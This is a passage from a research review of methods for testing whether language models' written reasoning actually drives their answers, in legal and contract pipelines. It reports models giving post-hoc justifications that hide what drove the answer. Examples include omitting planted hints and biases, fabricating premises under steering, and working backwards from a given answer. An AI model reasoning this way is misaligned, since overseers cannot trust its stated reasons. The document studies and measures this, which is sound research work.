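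The distinction matters for fixing a pipeline, but it doesn't make the original answer faithful. A model that can't run a query didn't reach its first verdict by running it. The verdict and the query matched because both came from the same table, or by luck. The first answer could be faithful only if the model can usually apply the rule and slips occasionally.

Closing the direct path also had a price. The table shows average accuracy across the twelve models.

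| Benchmark | Model gives the answer | Tool gives the answer |
|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | 28% | 29% |
| AVeriTeC | 59% | 50% |
| TabFact | 49% | 28% |
| CRUXEval | 40% | 30% |

Some of these losses must come from failed tool calls, but the 21-point drop on TabFact probably also happened because many of the queries were wrong. A model that writes a bad query can still get the right answer by reading the table instead, while a tool runs the query as written. Systems built around a program trade this accuracy for faithfulness by design.

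Writing the intermediate result can lower accuracy. On the fact-checking benchmark, the eleven models with results for both conditions were right 82% of the time when they answered directly and 61% when they filled in the checklist first. Ten of them did worse with the checklist, and one stayed the same. On TabFact, the gain from writing a query, from 41% to 49%, includes the largest model only in the second figure. Without that model, the gain is about 6 points instead of 8.

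### When ignoring an edit is reasonable

When an edit contradicts the input, a model can fail the edit test by answering correctly. Suppose the final call in the contract pipeline receives the full clause and a list edited to read, "Supplier: obtain the customer's consent to a change of control." The clause requires only notice. A good lawyer who noticed the conflict would trust the clause and answer "no", but a model that did the same would fail the test.

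The model's behaviour still shows that the list didn't determine the answer, which is what a reader of the list would want to know. But it doesn't show that the model ignores lists in general, since the model may rely on a list that agrees with the clause and drop one that doesn't. When the model can still see the input, editing the list tests which of two conflicting sources it follows, and there may be good reasons for that choice.

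*Breaking the Chain* gives the model no chance to state those reasons. Somov and colleagues switched off built-in reasoning in models that have it, and the model had to answer immediately after the edited text. With reasoning on, it could have written that the trace contained an error before giving the answer for the original code, and a reader would have known that the answer was no longer based on the trace.

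Models with reasoning switched on often recover from bad steps. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) altered the reasoning of nine such models and had them continue from the altered version. The changes included wrong steps, invented mathematical facts and unrelated text from Wikipedia. All nine models could solve the original problems, and most still reached the right answer in nearly every case after the changes. Larger models recovered more reliably.

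von Recum and colleagues link this recovery to expressions of doubt such as "wait" or "let me check". Irrelevant or misleading insertions could more than triple the length of the reasoning as the models worked their way back. When the researchers merely reworded the reasoning and kept its meaning, the models expressed less doubt and got more answers wrong. What counts here as robustness would lower a model's score in *Breaking the Chain*. The important difference for a reader is whether the model says that it has rejected a step or rejects it silently.

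A test in which the model follows the edit can also be misleading, because the model may just be copying the last thing it read. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, edited worked solutions to school maths problems that end with a line such as "The answer is 24". Corrupting the last third of these solutions lowered a small model's accuracy by 76 points. When Garcia first removed the answer line and kept all the reasoning, the same kind of corruption lowered accuracy by only 4 points, so most of the apparent dependence on the final steps was dependence on the answer line.

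In another test, the reasoning was correct but its last line gave a wrong answer. Models with about 7 billion parameters followed the wrong line almost every time. A 14-billion-parameter model did so 30% of the time, and a 32-billion-parameter model only about 1% of the time. This matters for pipelines whose intermediate results already contain an answer, like the contract summaries in which GPT-4o copied out an answer option. Editing that option would very likely change the final answer, whether or not the rest of the summary influenced it.

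These experiments also don't cover the strongest current models. An edit test has to insert text into what the model processes as its own output, and companies with closed models generally don't allow that. *RFEval* tried presenting the altered reasoning in an ordinary conversation instead, but the models often treated it as the user's writing.

### Edits to free-form reasoning

In most pipelines, the intermediate result is prose, not a rubric or query, and no fixed rule determines what the answer should be after an edit. Researchers need another way to judge whether the answer changed as it should, and their results depend heavily on the method they choose.

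In *Project Ariadne*, Khanzadeh (2026) tested an agent built on GPT-4o by reversing the logic of its first reasoning step. The agent then rewrote the later steps and gave a new answer, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored how similar this was to the original answer. A case counted as a violation if the two answers were nearly the same despite the reversal. The violation rate was 20% for maths, 92% for general knowledge and 96% for science. On a question about global warming, the altered step denied that humans were causing it, but the new answer was almost identical to the original.

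This test is weaker than the one in *Breaking the Chain*, partly because the agent rewrote the later steps, as in the 2023 mistake test, and could correct the false step. Khanzadeh reports that it often did. An agent that went back to the truth about global warming was also doing what most users would want.

The numbers are also hard to trust. The set-up has 500 questions, but the discussion of the results is about 30 audited pieces of reasoning. A rate of 96% requires at least 23 cases and a rate of 92% requires at least 12, so the rates for science and general knowledge can't both come from those 30. The broad contrast is still believable, because GPT-4o can answer many factual questions from memory regardless of its first step, while a calculation is more likely to need the steps.

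*RFEval* is a larger and more careful test, and its result on maths is different. It inserts a flawed argument at the start of a model's reasoning and lets the model continue. The model passes if the flaw changes the position taken in its reasoning or its answer, and if it explains any later change of position. Twelve open reasoning models failed in 49.7% of cases. They passed only 28% of the time on maths and 24% on code, mostly because they later changed position without explaining why. Under the scoring formula, a model that openly rejects the flaw and never changes its position also fails, which seems too strict.

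Larger models did not consistently score higher. Qwen3 rose from 42% at 8 billion parameters to 73% at 32 billion, while OpenAI's gpt-oss fell from 32% at 20 billion to 28% at 120 billion. Training seems to matter more than size. In two model families, scores were 10 to 14 points lower when ordinary training on examples was supplemented with reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. These rewards don't depend on whether the model's written reasoning is consistent with its answer.

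Legal questions had the highest pass rate, at 70%, with individual models ranging from 40% to 91%. The researchers suggest that legal questions allow several defensible lines of argument, so a model can continue from a flawed one without contradicting itself. The high pass rate is only partly reassuring because the inserted arguments all supported wrong answers, so a model could pass by accepting a bad legal argument and following it to the wrong conclusion.

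## Tests that change the law or the facts of a case

Editing a model's reasoning but not its input can make the two conflict. Most legal researchers avoid this conflict by changing the case instead. They replace the law the model must apply, or alter a fact that decides the outcome, and let the model reason again from the start.

In nearly all of these tests, the model writes its reasoning and its verdict in a single call. The results are therefore relevant to the individual stages of a pipeline, such as the final judgement, but do not show whether one stage uses another's output.

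The supply contract illustrates both kinds of change. Suppose a rival company buys the supplier, and the question is whether the supplier needed the customer's consent. The answer is "no". If the supplier had transferred the contract to the rival instead, the answer would be "yes". If the facts stay the same but the question becomes whether the supplier had to give notice, the answer is also "yes", because a different rule applies.

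### Swapping the law

Sadhu and colleagues tested whether verdicts depend on the legal authority that models cite. They used seven open-weight models with 8 to 70 billion parameters and about 30 cases per condition. Each model had to reason step by step, name the authority it relied on and finish with a verdict. It then received the same facts with a different authority.

| Dataset | Original question | What changed | Answers that changed |
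|---|---|---|---|
| European human rights cases | Was there a violation of Article 8 (private and family life)? | Article 3 (torture and inhuman treatment) replaced Article 8 | 31.0–58.6% |
| US Supreme Court opinions | Is this mainly about criminal procedure? | Economic activity replaced criminal procedure | 30.0–76.7% |
| ContractNLI (non-disclosure agreements) | Does the contract require notice of a legally compelled disclosure? | A ban on solicitation replaced the notice duty | 43.3–50.0% |
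| CaseHOLD (excerpts from US decisions) | Which of five holdings belongs in the gap? | "Doe v. Roe" replaced the name of the cited precedent | 0.0–21.7% |

The models named the right authority at high rates, but except on CaseHOLD, the question itself names the article, subject or obligation, and the models typically repeated it in their opening sentence. A high naming rate therefore mostly shows that the models followed the instruction, and a lawyer can learn almost nothing from it about whether they applied the authority.

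The 70-billion-parameter model, which was run on only the two court tests, had the highest rate on the Supreme Court opinions but a typical 40.0% on the human rights cases. A model trained for legal reasoning was also unexceptional overall, though Sadhu and colleagues had to reconstruct it from partly published components. With 30 cases, a 40% rate has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points, so most of the differences between models could be due to chance.

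### When an unchanged verdict is correct

Suppose prison staff read a detainee's medical letters without consent. A court could well find a violation of Article 8 but not of Article 3, so the verdict should change when the article does. If the staff had done nothing wrong, the right verdict would be "no violation" under both articles. A model could then give that verdict both times and still have considered each article properly.

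On CaseHOLD, a model that changes its answer when the precedent's name becomes "Doe v. Roe" is usually making a mistake. The excerpt and the five candidate holdings stay the same, so the correct holding does too. Sadhu and colleagues acknowledge that the name may be redundant because the excerpt contains enough information. The low rates of changed answers on this dataset are therefore not evidence of unfaithfulness, and one could even count them in the models' favour.

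The Supreme Court opinions are easier to interpret. Each opinion has one main subject, and half of the sample was about criminal procedure. For that half, the answer should change from "yes" to "no" when the question switches from criminal procedure to economic activity. A perfect model would change at least 50% of its answers, and three of the seven models changed fewer. However, as Sadhu and colleagues admit, a subject category is not really a legal authority, so this tests classification more than legal reasoning.

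An unchanged verdict can be correct, so the researchers repeated the test on cases where the right answers to the two questions differ. A model that always answered correctly would change its verdict every time. On contracts, the rate of changed verdicts rose for all six models, to between 50.0% and 66.7%. It was 21.4% to 53.3% on human rights cases and 33.3% to 66.7% on Supreme Court opinions.

Those rates are still far below 100%, but ordinary mistakes can account for some of the gap. When the right answers differ, a model changes its verdict if it gets both questions right or both wrong. If it answers each correctly with probability a, and its errors are independent, then

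expected rate of change = a² + (1 − a)²

A model that always uses the correct authority but answers correctly only 77% of the time would change its verdict in about 64% of cases. The table compares each model's measured rate, in percent, with the rate expected from its accuracy on the original question in the main sample.

| Model | Human rights, expected / measured | Supreme Court, expected / measured | Contracts, expected / measured |
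|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 80 / 48 | 72 / 33 | 64 / 67 |
| Qwen3-14B | 72 / 52 | 61 / 37 | 61 / 67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57 / 53 | 87 / 52 | 51 / 50 |
| Llama-3-8B | 50 / 21 | 61 / 47 | 61 / 64 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 56 / 43 | 72 / 67 | 64 / 67 |

On contracts, the measured rates are about what careless but faithful models would produce, though only 10 to 12 contracts per model qualified for this comparison, too few to rule out a real problem. On the court cases, all ten measured rates are below the expected ones, several by 20 points or more. Some of that shortfall may be because the second question was harder than the first, or because the selected cases were harder. But the rates would also fall short if models formed a general impression of the facts and gave the same verdict whichever article the question named.

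### Rewording the question

Sadhu and colleagues also reworded the question in the human rights cases without altering its meaning, and between 13.8% and 23.3% of the verdicts changed. For every model, swapping the article changed at least twice as many verdicts. So the article does influence the verdict, but some of the changes after a swap are probably just instability.

Sadhu and colleagues also replaced the second authority with a made-up one that has no legal standing. Qwen3-14B changed its verdict in 51.7% of the human rights cases with the made-up authority, compared with 31.0% with the real Article 3. This test isn't a good measure of instability, because nobody can violate an article that doesn't exist. A sensible model would answer "no violation" every time, which would change about half its verdicts in a sample where half the cases were violations. Sadhu and colleagues use the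 test as another measure of instability and consider the mixed results unresolved.

All five models tested changed their verdicts more often when the pair of articles was 6 (fair trial) and 14 (discrimination) than when it was 8 and 3. Gemma-3-12B's rate of changed verdicts was 63.3% with the first pair and 36.7% with the second. A single percentage therefore can't describe how much a model relies on the law it cites.

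### Changing a decisive fact

The other approach keeps the law the same and changes the case. Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JPO* (short for Juris Policy Optimization), trained models to predict the outcome of Chinese criminal cases in four written steps: the key facts, the relevant articles, the charge and the sentence. The training has two stages:

1. A larger "teacher" model receives the facts and the court's actual judgment and writes a four-step rationale. The smaller model learns to produce the rationale and the judgment from the facts alone.
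2. Reinforcement learning rewards the smaller model for correct articles, charges and sentences, for including all four steps, and for steps that fit together.

Collaborators with legal training changed one decisive fact, such as the amount of drugs or the severity of an injury, in each of 500 cases. The model passed the test if its cited article, charge or sentence changed in the direction the law required.

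In one of the paper's cases, a man pushed his neighbour during an argument about drainage pipes, and the neighbour broke a leg. The injury counts as minor, and causing a minor injury carries up to three years in prison. If an editor changed the injury to a serious one, the range would be three to ten years, so the predicted sentence should rise.

The researchers also varied the order of the training rationales. In early experiments, the teacher often started from the verdict and worked backwards to explain it. The researchers retrained the model on such rationales and compared it with one trained on rationales that work forwards from the facts.

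| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Passed the changed-fact test |
|---|---|
| Before this training | 43% |
| First stage only, forward rationales | 61% |
| Both stages, backward rationales | 60% |
| Both stages, forward rationales | 83% |

The last two rows are the most informative because only the rationales differ. Forward rationales raised the pass rate by 23 points but barely affected accuracy in predicting sentences. The two models scored 0.551 and 0.522, roughly equivalent to being 20% and 22% off. Most of the benefit of writing the rationales forwards therefore doesn't appear in the sentence scores.

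However, "forwards" describes only the order of the text. The teacher model had the court's judgment in both versions, and in the forward version it was prompted to explain "how to deduce the judgment result". Kang and colleagues concede that these rationales may be post-hoc. The order could still matter, because the facts the smaller model lists can affect the charge only if it writes them first.

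The test is also fairly lenient. If the law requires an increase, a predicted prison sentence that rises from 10 months to 11 passes, even if the correct sentence would be four years. A model whose predictions moved up or down at random would pass about half the time, so 60% and 61% are unimpressive, but 83% is well above chance.

Kang and colleagues interpret the result as evidence that the written reasoning drives the prediction. The test can't establish that, because the model can still predict the sentence directly from the case description. It could respond perfectly to every edit while ignoring its own four steps.

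Editing the facts of a case also can't expose a reason based on a fact that isn't there to edit. In the drainage case, the model reduced the sentence for voluntary surrender, but the facts printed with the case don't mention one. The answer still looks reasonable, because the model predicted 10 months and the real sentence was 12.

Testing the stated reasons as well as the verdict would come closer to measuring faithfulness. Sadhu and colleagues describe one such study, Jambula's *FACET* (2026), which altered the facts of US tort cases and checked whether models changed the weight they attributed to each factor. Models adjusted the weight for moderately standard factors but not for the most standard ones, possibly because they mention textbook factors by default, whatever the facts of the case.

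### Edits that should make no difference

Kang and colleagues describe no control edits, meaning changes to facts that shouldn't affect the outcome. Without them, it is hard to tell whether a model understands which facts matter or reacts to any change. *Which Changes Matter? (2026)* makes this distinction central to its evaluation of a system that predicts which statutes apply. It separately tests edits that should change the prediction and edits that should not.

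*HOLogicBench* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports results for both kinds of edit. Its legal and financial cases have all the rules written out in the prompt, including some from invented legal systems, so models can't rely on remembered law. A proof-checking program verified the correct answers. For each of 250 cases, the researchers made one edit that changed the right answer and another that didn't. The table gives the results in percent.

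| Measure | MiniMax-M3, reasoning on | MiniMax-M3, reasoning off | GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on the original case | 58.4 | 56.4 | 54.8 |
| Of those, also right after the decisive edit | 87.0 | 75.9 | 86.9 |
| Answer changed or missing after the control edit | 23.6 | 34.0 | 22.8 |
| Right on all three versions | 47.6 | 38.0 | 42.8 |

In the third row, an irrelevant edit changed a quarter to a third of the answers. This makes the models look much less reliable than the other rows suggest, where they seem quite responsive to the facts.

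The instability is mostly in cases the models hadn't mastered. By these figures, MiniMax-M3 with reasoning on was right both before and after the decisive edit in 127 cases. The control edit disturbed only 8 of those, compared with 51 of the other 123. Answering correctly both before and after the decisive edit is therefore reasonably good evidence that the model can apply the rules to that case.

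Turning on MiniMax-M3's reasoning barely changed its accuracy on the original cases, but it made the model's answers respond better to decisive edits and less to irrelevant ones. This is some of the better evidence that reasoning before answering improves more than accuracy. However, missing answers count as failures, so they may account for part of the difference.

A model can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. In a separate check of 80 correct answers from four models, a stronger model found reasoning errors in 12.

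### Models that learn the test

A model can also pass edit tests by learning how researchers construct them. In *PROSE*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) built 11,478 pairs of Chinese criminal cases. In each pair, the facts of one case establish the charge, while the other case differs in one decisive condition, so its facts do not. The change might concern the elements of the offence, whether the act was unlawful, or whether the defendant was culpable.

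Pairs like these prevent a model from scoring well just by acquitting more often. A model that convicts too readily can improve on the second case by acquitting more defendants overall, but it will then wrongly acquit defendants in the first.

After fine-tuning on such pairs, Qwen3-8B scored nearly 99% on new ones. The researchers then gave it cases from two other collections, with the decisive evidence removed or only the accusation left. It still found the charge established in 94% and 97% of those cases, up from 85% and 63% before fine-tuning, so the training had made it worse at noticing missing evidence.

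Wang and colleagues suspect that the model had learned shortcuts specific to the paired cases. A language model helped write the altered versions and may have left traces in their wording. Kang and colleagues' model is less likely to have this problem because it was trained on real judgments rather than edited pairs. But trying to fix a pipeline by training it on the same kind of edits later used to test it could teach it similar shortcuts.

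One of the methods that Wang and colleagues compared is closer to a multi-stage pipeline, because it asks the model separately about the offence, unlawfulness and culpability. With Qwen3-8B, this method tended to reject the charge even when there was enough evidence. This may be because a doubt at any stage can lead to an acquittal if every stage has to confirm guilt.

### Which change tests what

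Changing a fact tests whether a model responds to the case, but a model can do so without using the law it cites. Suppose we change the neighbour's injury from minor to serious, and the predicted sentence rises from 10 months to four years. The model may have applied the statute, or it may have learned from thousands of judgments that serious injuries go with long sentences. We can't tell which from the citation, because Article 234 of the Chinese Criminal Law covers both minor and serious injuries, so a correct answer cites it before and after the edit.

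Changing the legal authority is a better test of whether the citation affects the verdict. If the law requires a different verdict under Article 3 and the model repeats the one it gave under Article 8, the cited article probably didn't determine either verdict. But Sadhu and colleagues changed the article in the question, where the model could read it directly, so a changed verdict shows only that the question mattered. The sentence in which the model named the article may have had no effect.

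Amending the text of a law would avoid some of these difficulties, because the facts, the question and the article number could all stay the same while the rule changed. In *LawShift*, Han, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this for 31 types of statutory change and found that five leading models for predicting judgments had significant trouble responding. According to *TW-LegalBench* (2026), which summarises that work, the models fell back on outdated legal concepts from their training data. This is a particular problem for a system that has to give reasons, because it could cite the current article while applying the old rule.

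Few legal benchmarks could detect a model using the wrong version of a statute. *NitiBench+ (2026)* reviewed 53 legal benchmarks and found that 44 cite statutes in their reference answers. Only 9 identify the version of the statute, and none grades a model on whether it used the right one.

In a pipeline, researchers could make these changes at each handover. For the supply contract, they could test the extraction by amending the clause to require consent for a change of control and checking whether the extracted list includes the new duty. They could then test the final judgement by giving the final call the old list and the new one in turn, without the clause, and seeing whether the verdict changes. From the overall verdict alone, they could not tell which stage had failed.

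## Evidence that models settle on an answer before reasoning

A model can respond correctly to every change in the facts or the law and still settle on its verdict before writing its reasons. Whether reasoning is post-hoc justification depends partly on timing, because reasoning can't have produced an answer that was already fixed when the model started writing. Researchers therefore try to find out what a model would answer before it has written any reasoning, or partway through.

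*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes between whether the right answer is available and whether it is stable. The right answer is available at some point in the reasoning if the model gives it when stopped there and asked. It is stable if the model also gives it at every later point tested. A model can have the right answer available early and still reason its way to a wrong one. A stable answer doesn't prove that the remaining steps did nothing, since the model could be using them to check a correct answer, which would leave it unchanged.

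### Influences that the reasoning leaves out

The early evidence came only from models' behaviour. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues reordered the options in multiple-choice prompts so that the correct one always had the same letter. Barez and colleagues recount that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed this pattern but never mentioned it in their explanations. When the bias pointed to wrong answers, accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and the models wrote detailed reasons for those answers. In the same year, Lanham and colleagues found that models ignored changes to their reasoning much more often on some tasks than on others.

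Later work showed that this can happen without a planted cue. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, describe a 2025 study in which Arcuschin and colleagues asked models pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" The models had systematic biases towards "yes" or "no" and justified them in their reasoning. Anyone can run a similar check on a contract pipeline by asking both whether the supplier needs consent and whether it may proceed without consent. If the system answers "yes" to both and gives reasons each time, at least one set of reasons is unsound.

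Newer models acknowledge planted hints more often, but still not reliably. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hint, such as a user's suggested answer. When a hint changed the answer, the models acknowledged it in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. An earlier study found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

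In a keyword search, Young found signs of models acknowledging the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers that followed. A pipeline that passes on the answer without the reasoning would therefore often lose the only mention of the hint.

If a hint changes a model's answer but the written reasoning doesn't mention it, the reasoning is incomplete. The omission doesn't show when the model settled on its answer, because the hint could have changed the answer early, late or through the written steps.

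### Predicting the answer before the first step

Cox and colleagues looked for the answer inside the model. As a model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that uses these numbers to predict something, in this case the answer the model will eventually give. They tested five small models (1.5 to 9 billion parameters) on four tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a sentence about sport is plausible:

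1. The model reads a question that ends with "Let's think step by step:". The researchers record its activations at the final colon, before it has written any reasoning.
2. The model reasons and answers. After 500 questions, the researchers average the recorded activations separately for the questions it answered "yes" and "no". The difference between the averages gives a direction, w = μ(yes) − μ(no).
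3. For 500 new questions, they measure how closely the activations at the colon point in the direction w. A high score predicts "yes".

The result is an AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" question gets a higher score than a randomly chosen "no" question. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The table shows averages over the five models.

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Probe's AUC |
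|---|---|---|---|
| Spot an anachronism | 78% | 80% | 0.996 |
| Judge whether behaviour is acceptable | 86% | 86% | 0.996 |
| Judge whether a sports sentence is plausible | 72% | 82% | 0.910 |
| Decide whether a conclusion follows | 69% | 78% | 0.748 |

On the first two tasks, the probe predicted the models' answers almost perfectly, and reasoning barely improved those answers. The probe also predicted the models' mistakes. The smallest Qwen model was right on only 67.2% of the anachronism questions when it reasoned, yet the probe's AUC was 0.988. About a third of the model's answers were wrong, so a probe that only detected anachronisms would have scored far lower, unless most of the wrong answers were replies that the researchers' parser couldn't read. The written reasoning apparently did little to correct the model's initial answer.

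Cox and colleagues suggest that the result is weaker on logic because models work out those answers while they reason. They also say that the probe generally does worse on tasks where reasoning helps more. The averages don't fit this pattern well, since reasoning raised accuracy by similar amounts on sport (9 points) and logic (10 points), but the AUCs were far apart. On logic, Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning (24 points) and also had the most predictable answers (AUC 0.878). So a model can strongly favour its eventual answer before reasoning and still benefit from reasoning, perhaps because it helps in borderline cases.

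Misleading reasoning can still change a model's early leaning, even when the model doesn't need reasoning to answer. When the researchers replaced the reasoning with dots, the models changed at most 20% of their answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But replacing it with misleading reasoning on the anachronism task made every model change more than half of its answers.

### Pushing the model towards the other answer

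A probe might pick up something that accompanies the answer without influencing it. To check, Cox and colleagues added a multiple of w to the model's activations as it wrote, to push it towards "yes" or "no". This changed answers more often than adding a random vector of the same size.

On one question about Lionel Messi, the model normally stated a true premise and answered correctly. When the researchers pushed it towards "yes", it wrote that "Lionel Messi is a basketball player" and gave the wrong answer. In other cases, the model stated true premises but drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them.

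The Messi example may be a rationalisation, or the push may have changed the premise, which then changed the answer. Cases where the premises are true but don't support the conclusion are better evidence that the answer didn't come from the reasoning. However, Cox and colleagues kept pushing while the model wrote its final answer, so they may have changed the answer directly. They acknowledge this and don't claim to have edited a decision the model made beforehand.

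The probe also had some success in predicting the answers of the one reasoning model tested, but pushing rarely changed them. The strongest evidence for settling on an answer before the first step therefore comes from small, older models on easy questions with two possible answers, and "does the supplier need consent?" is unfortunately that kind of question.

### Settling partway through

Results differ on harder problems. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) tested three reasoning models on maths, logic and graduate science questions. They stopped the reasoning after every sentence, asked for an answer and recorded the model's confidence in it.

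Confidence tended to rise suddenly. When gpt-oss-20b worked on competition maths, the largest rise after a single sentence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Scalena and colleagues call the sentence with the largest rise the commitment boundary. Gemma 4 26B often reached it after 13% to 23% of its reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. The models kept hedging and rechecking after that point, but the answer they would have given changed little.

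These results don't show how often models settle on an answer before reasoning, because Scalena and colleagues excluded every case in which the model could answer correctly without reasoning. They do suggest that when a model needs its reasoning, it may need only the first part. Before the boundary, models sometimes assigned fairly high confidence to one or more wrong answers and then revised them, so this early reasoning seems to help determine the answer.

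To test the two parts separately, Scalena and colleagues changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on a harder set of maths problems.

| Share of numbers changed | Answers kept after changes before the boundary | Answers kept after changes beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The gap is large, but the comparison exaggerates it. When the researchers changed the later numbers, they left the earlier reasoning intact in the prompt, but when they changed the earlier numbers, they removed everything after the boundary, so the model had nothing intact to rely on.

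Changing half of the numbers in the later steps altered 28% of the answers, so Scalena and colleagues overstate their case when they call these steps "epiphenomenal", meaning that they accompany the answer without affecting it. They also locate the boundary with hindsight. If a recheck had overturned the answer, they would normally have placed the boundary later, so it is partly true by definition that rechecks after the boundary don't change the answer.

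To save computation, they trained a probe to detect when a model had settled on an answer, then stopped the reasoning there. This is a fairer test because the probe has to find that point without hindsight. On competition maths, the most aggressive setting cut 39% of the reasoning but kept only 89% of the original accuracy. A more cautious setting cut 26% and kept 98%. On logic puzzles, cutting just 6% of the reasoning lowered accuracy from 97% to 86%. So some of the text after the apparent decision is unnecessary, but some of it was preventing mistakes.

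### Reasons written for a known answer

In some pipelines, the stage that writes the reasons receives the verdict as part of its input. Barez and colleagues illustrate the risk with an experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues gave a model a trigonometry problem with the hint "the answer is 4" and traced its internal computation. The model had worked backwards from the hint, writing down an intermediate value of 0.8 because that value would lead to 4. It then presented the steps as a derivation, so someone who saw only the 0.8 would take it as evidence for the answer.

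Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this situation on a larger scale in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*. Developers often have questions with good answers but no worked reasoning, so they ask a model to write reasoning that connects each question to its answer and use it as training data. The court rationales that Kang and colleagues used to train their sentencing model were written this way.

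Peng and colleagues measured the answer's influence on the reasoning in three ways. The first is how many of the answer's distinctive words appear in the reasoning. The second is how much seeing the answer reduces the model's uncertainty about what to write next:

pull = average over tokens of [H(next token | question, text so far) − H(next token | question, answer, text so far)]

Here H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The third is how much easier the answer is to predict from the question and the reasoning than from the question alone. The table shows the results on a common scale, where a higher score means more influence.

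| Instruction to the model | Shared words | Pull on each token | Answer predictable from reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect question and answer | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Don't reveal the answer until the end | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| A stronger version of the same | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| Write an abstract plan first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

Telling the model to hide the answer removed a few of the answer's words from the writing but increased the answer's influence on it by a modest 5 points. Peng and colleagues compare this to people who can't stop thinking of a white bear after being told not to, though that explanation is speculative. The instruction clearly failed to make the model reason as if it hadn't seen the answer.

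Having the model write a plan first worked better. It listed steps such as "calculate the ratio", without any values, and then wrote the reasoning from the list. The answer was still in the prompt, however, and had some influence. A pipeline designer who wants reasons that don't depend on the answer can more simply leave it out of the call that generates them.

The training results are harder to interpret. After training on reasoning written for known answers, Qwen3-8B's score on a competition maths exam fell from 70.0 to 33.3. Peng and colleagues say such reasoning can "actively teach harmful reasoning patterns". But the training questions were general chat requests with little advanced maths, and the best version of their own method reached only 44.2, so most of the loss probably had another cause. A smaller test on open-ended questions included ordinary reasoning written without the answer.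 The model scored 45.2 after training on that reasoning and 44.0 after training on reasoning written from the answer, a much smaller difference.

### Model judges and irrelevant labels

An irrelevant label can act like a known answer. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had five small open models judge which of two summaries was better. Each summary was labeled as the work of either a language model or an older kind of system. In most tests, the same model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so the labels did not indicate which was better.

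They compared three ways of judging summaries. In the first, the judge gives a verdict and a short explanation. In the second, it considers accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. In the third, it writes notes on those criteria, with quotations but no verdict, then scores the summaries from the notes alone and ranks them. It can't revise the notes once it starts scoring.

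In one test, the judges saw swapped labels, gave a verdict and then saw the true labels. They changed their verdict in 76% to 85% of cases with the first method, 76% to 82% with the second, and only 5% to 22% with the third. Ties may explain part of the difference, because judges that wrote notes first usually called the summaries a tie, which left less to revise. But judges using the second method also declared a tie in at least 71% of comparisons without labels, so ties can't explain all of it.

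Swapping the labels had barely changed the verdicts under the first method. Many of the later changes may therefore reflect a tendency to revise after a correction rather than a preference for one kind of author.

Tapwal and colleagues also report that explanations changed a great deal when the labels changed, even if the verdict stayed the same. The conclusion is plausible, but the average distance they report between explanations, 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1, is hard to believe. By their formula, explanations that supported the same verdict on the same texts would be close to opposites in meaning.

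A more convincing test lengthened one summary with redundant text. Under the first method, 30% to 55% of explanations used language that favoured the longer version. The figure was 48% to 70% when the judge considered the criteria before deciding, and 15% to 26% when it wrote notes first. A list of criteria gave the judges more ways to praise the padding, while having to collect evidence before any verdict made them less susceptible to it. None of these figures has a margin of error, so small differences between models mean little.

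### What the tests of faithfulness measure

Judging whether a text acknowledges a hint is also difficult. Young reports that three automatic classifiers, applied to the same 10,276 cases, gave overall acknowledgment rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. On hints in which a user suggests an answer, agreement between classifiers was as low as 0.06, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Differences between classifiers are too small to explain the range of 39.7% to 89.9% between models, but they could account for all of a 10-point gap between two studies.

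Other tests depend on a definition of faithfulness. *RFEval*, which inserts a flawed argument into a model's reasoning, requires both that the output be consistent and that the inserted argument causally influence it. Failures of consistency are more common, and a reader can detect them without access to the model.

Causal influence is harder to interpret. On the anachronism task, the models that Cox and colleagues tested rarely changed their answers when their own reasoning was removed, but usually did when they were given misleading reasoning. The misleading text had causal influence by the *RFEval* criterion, but this doesn't show that the models' own reasoning had produced their original answers. Inserting a contrary argument tests whether text can override a model's leaning, and a model can be easy to override even if it settled on an answer before it started to write.

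Inserting text can make reasoning look more important than it was, but deleting a step can have the opposite effect. Barez and colleagues point out that models often have several routes to the same answer, and that another route can take over when the first is blocked. The answer then stays the same even if the model had been using the deleted step.

Accuracy is also not a substitute for a test of faithfulness. *RFEval* reports a correlation of 0.09 between accuracy and its faithfulness score after adjusting for differences between models and tasks, with an uncertainty range that included zero.

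Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, compared a model's internal states when it answered directly with its internal states when it answered after reasoning. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time, and treated each feature as a concept. If the same concepts are active in both cases, one might conclude that the reasoning reflects how the model reaches its answer.

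To check, they removed the shared concepts from the direct run and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. Overlap predicted this drop poorly. Cases with above-median overlap had an above-median causal effect about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for cases in general. The shared concepts did matter as a group, since removing them had a much larger effect than removing the same number of other active concepts. So measuring how similar two internal states are doesn't show which of the shared concepts produced the answer.

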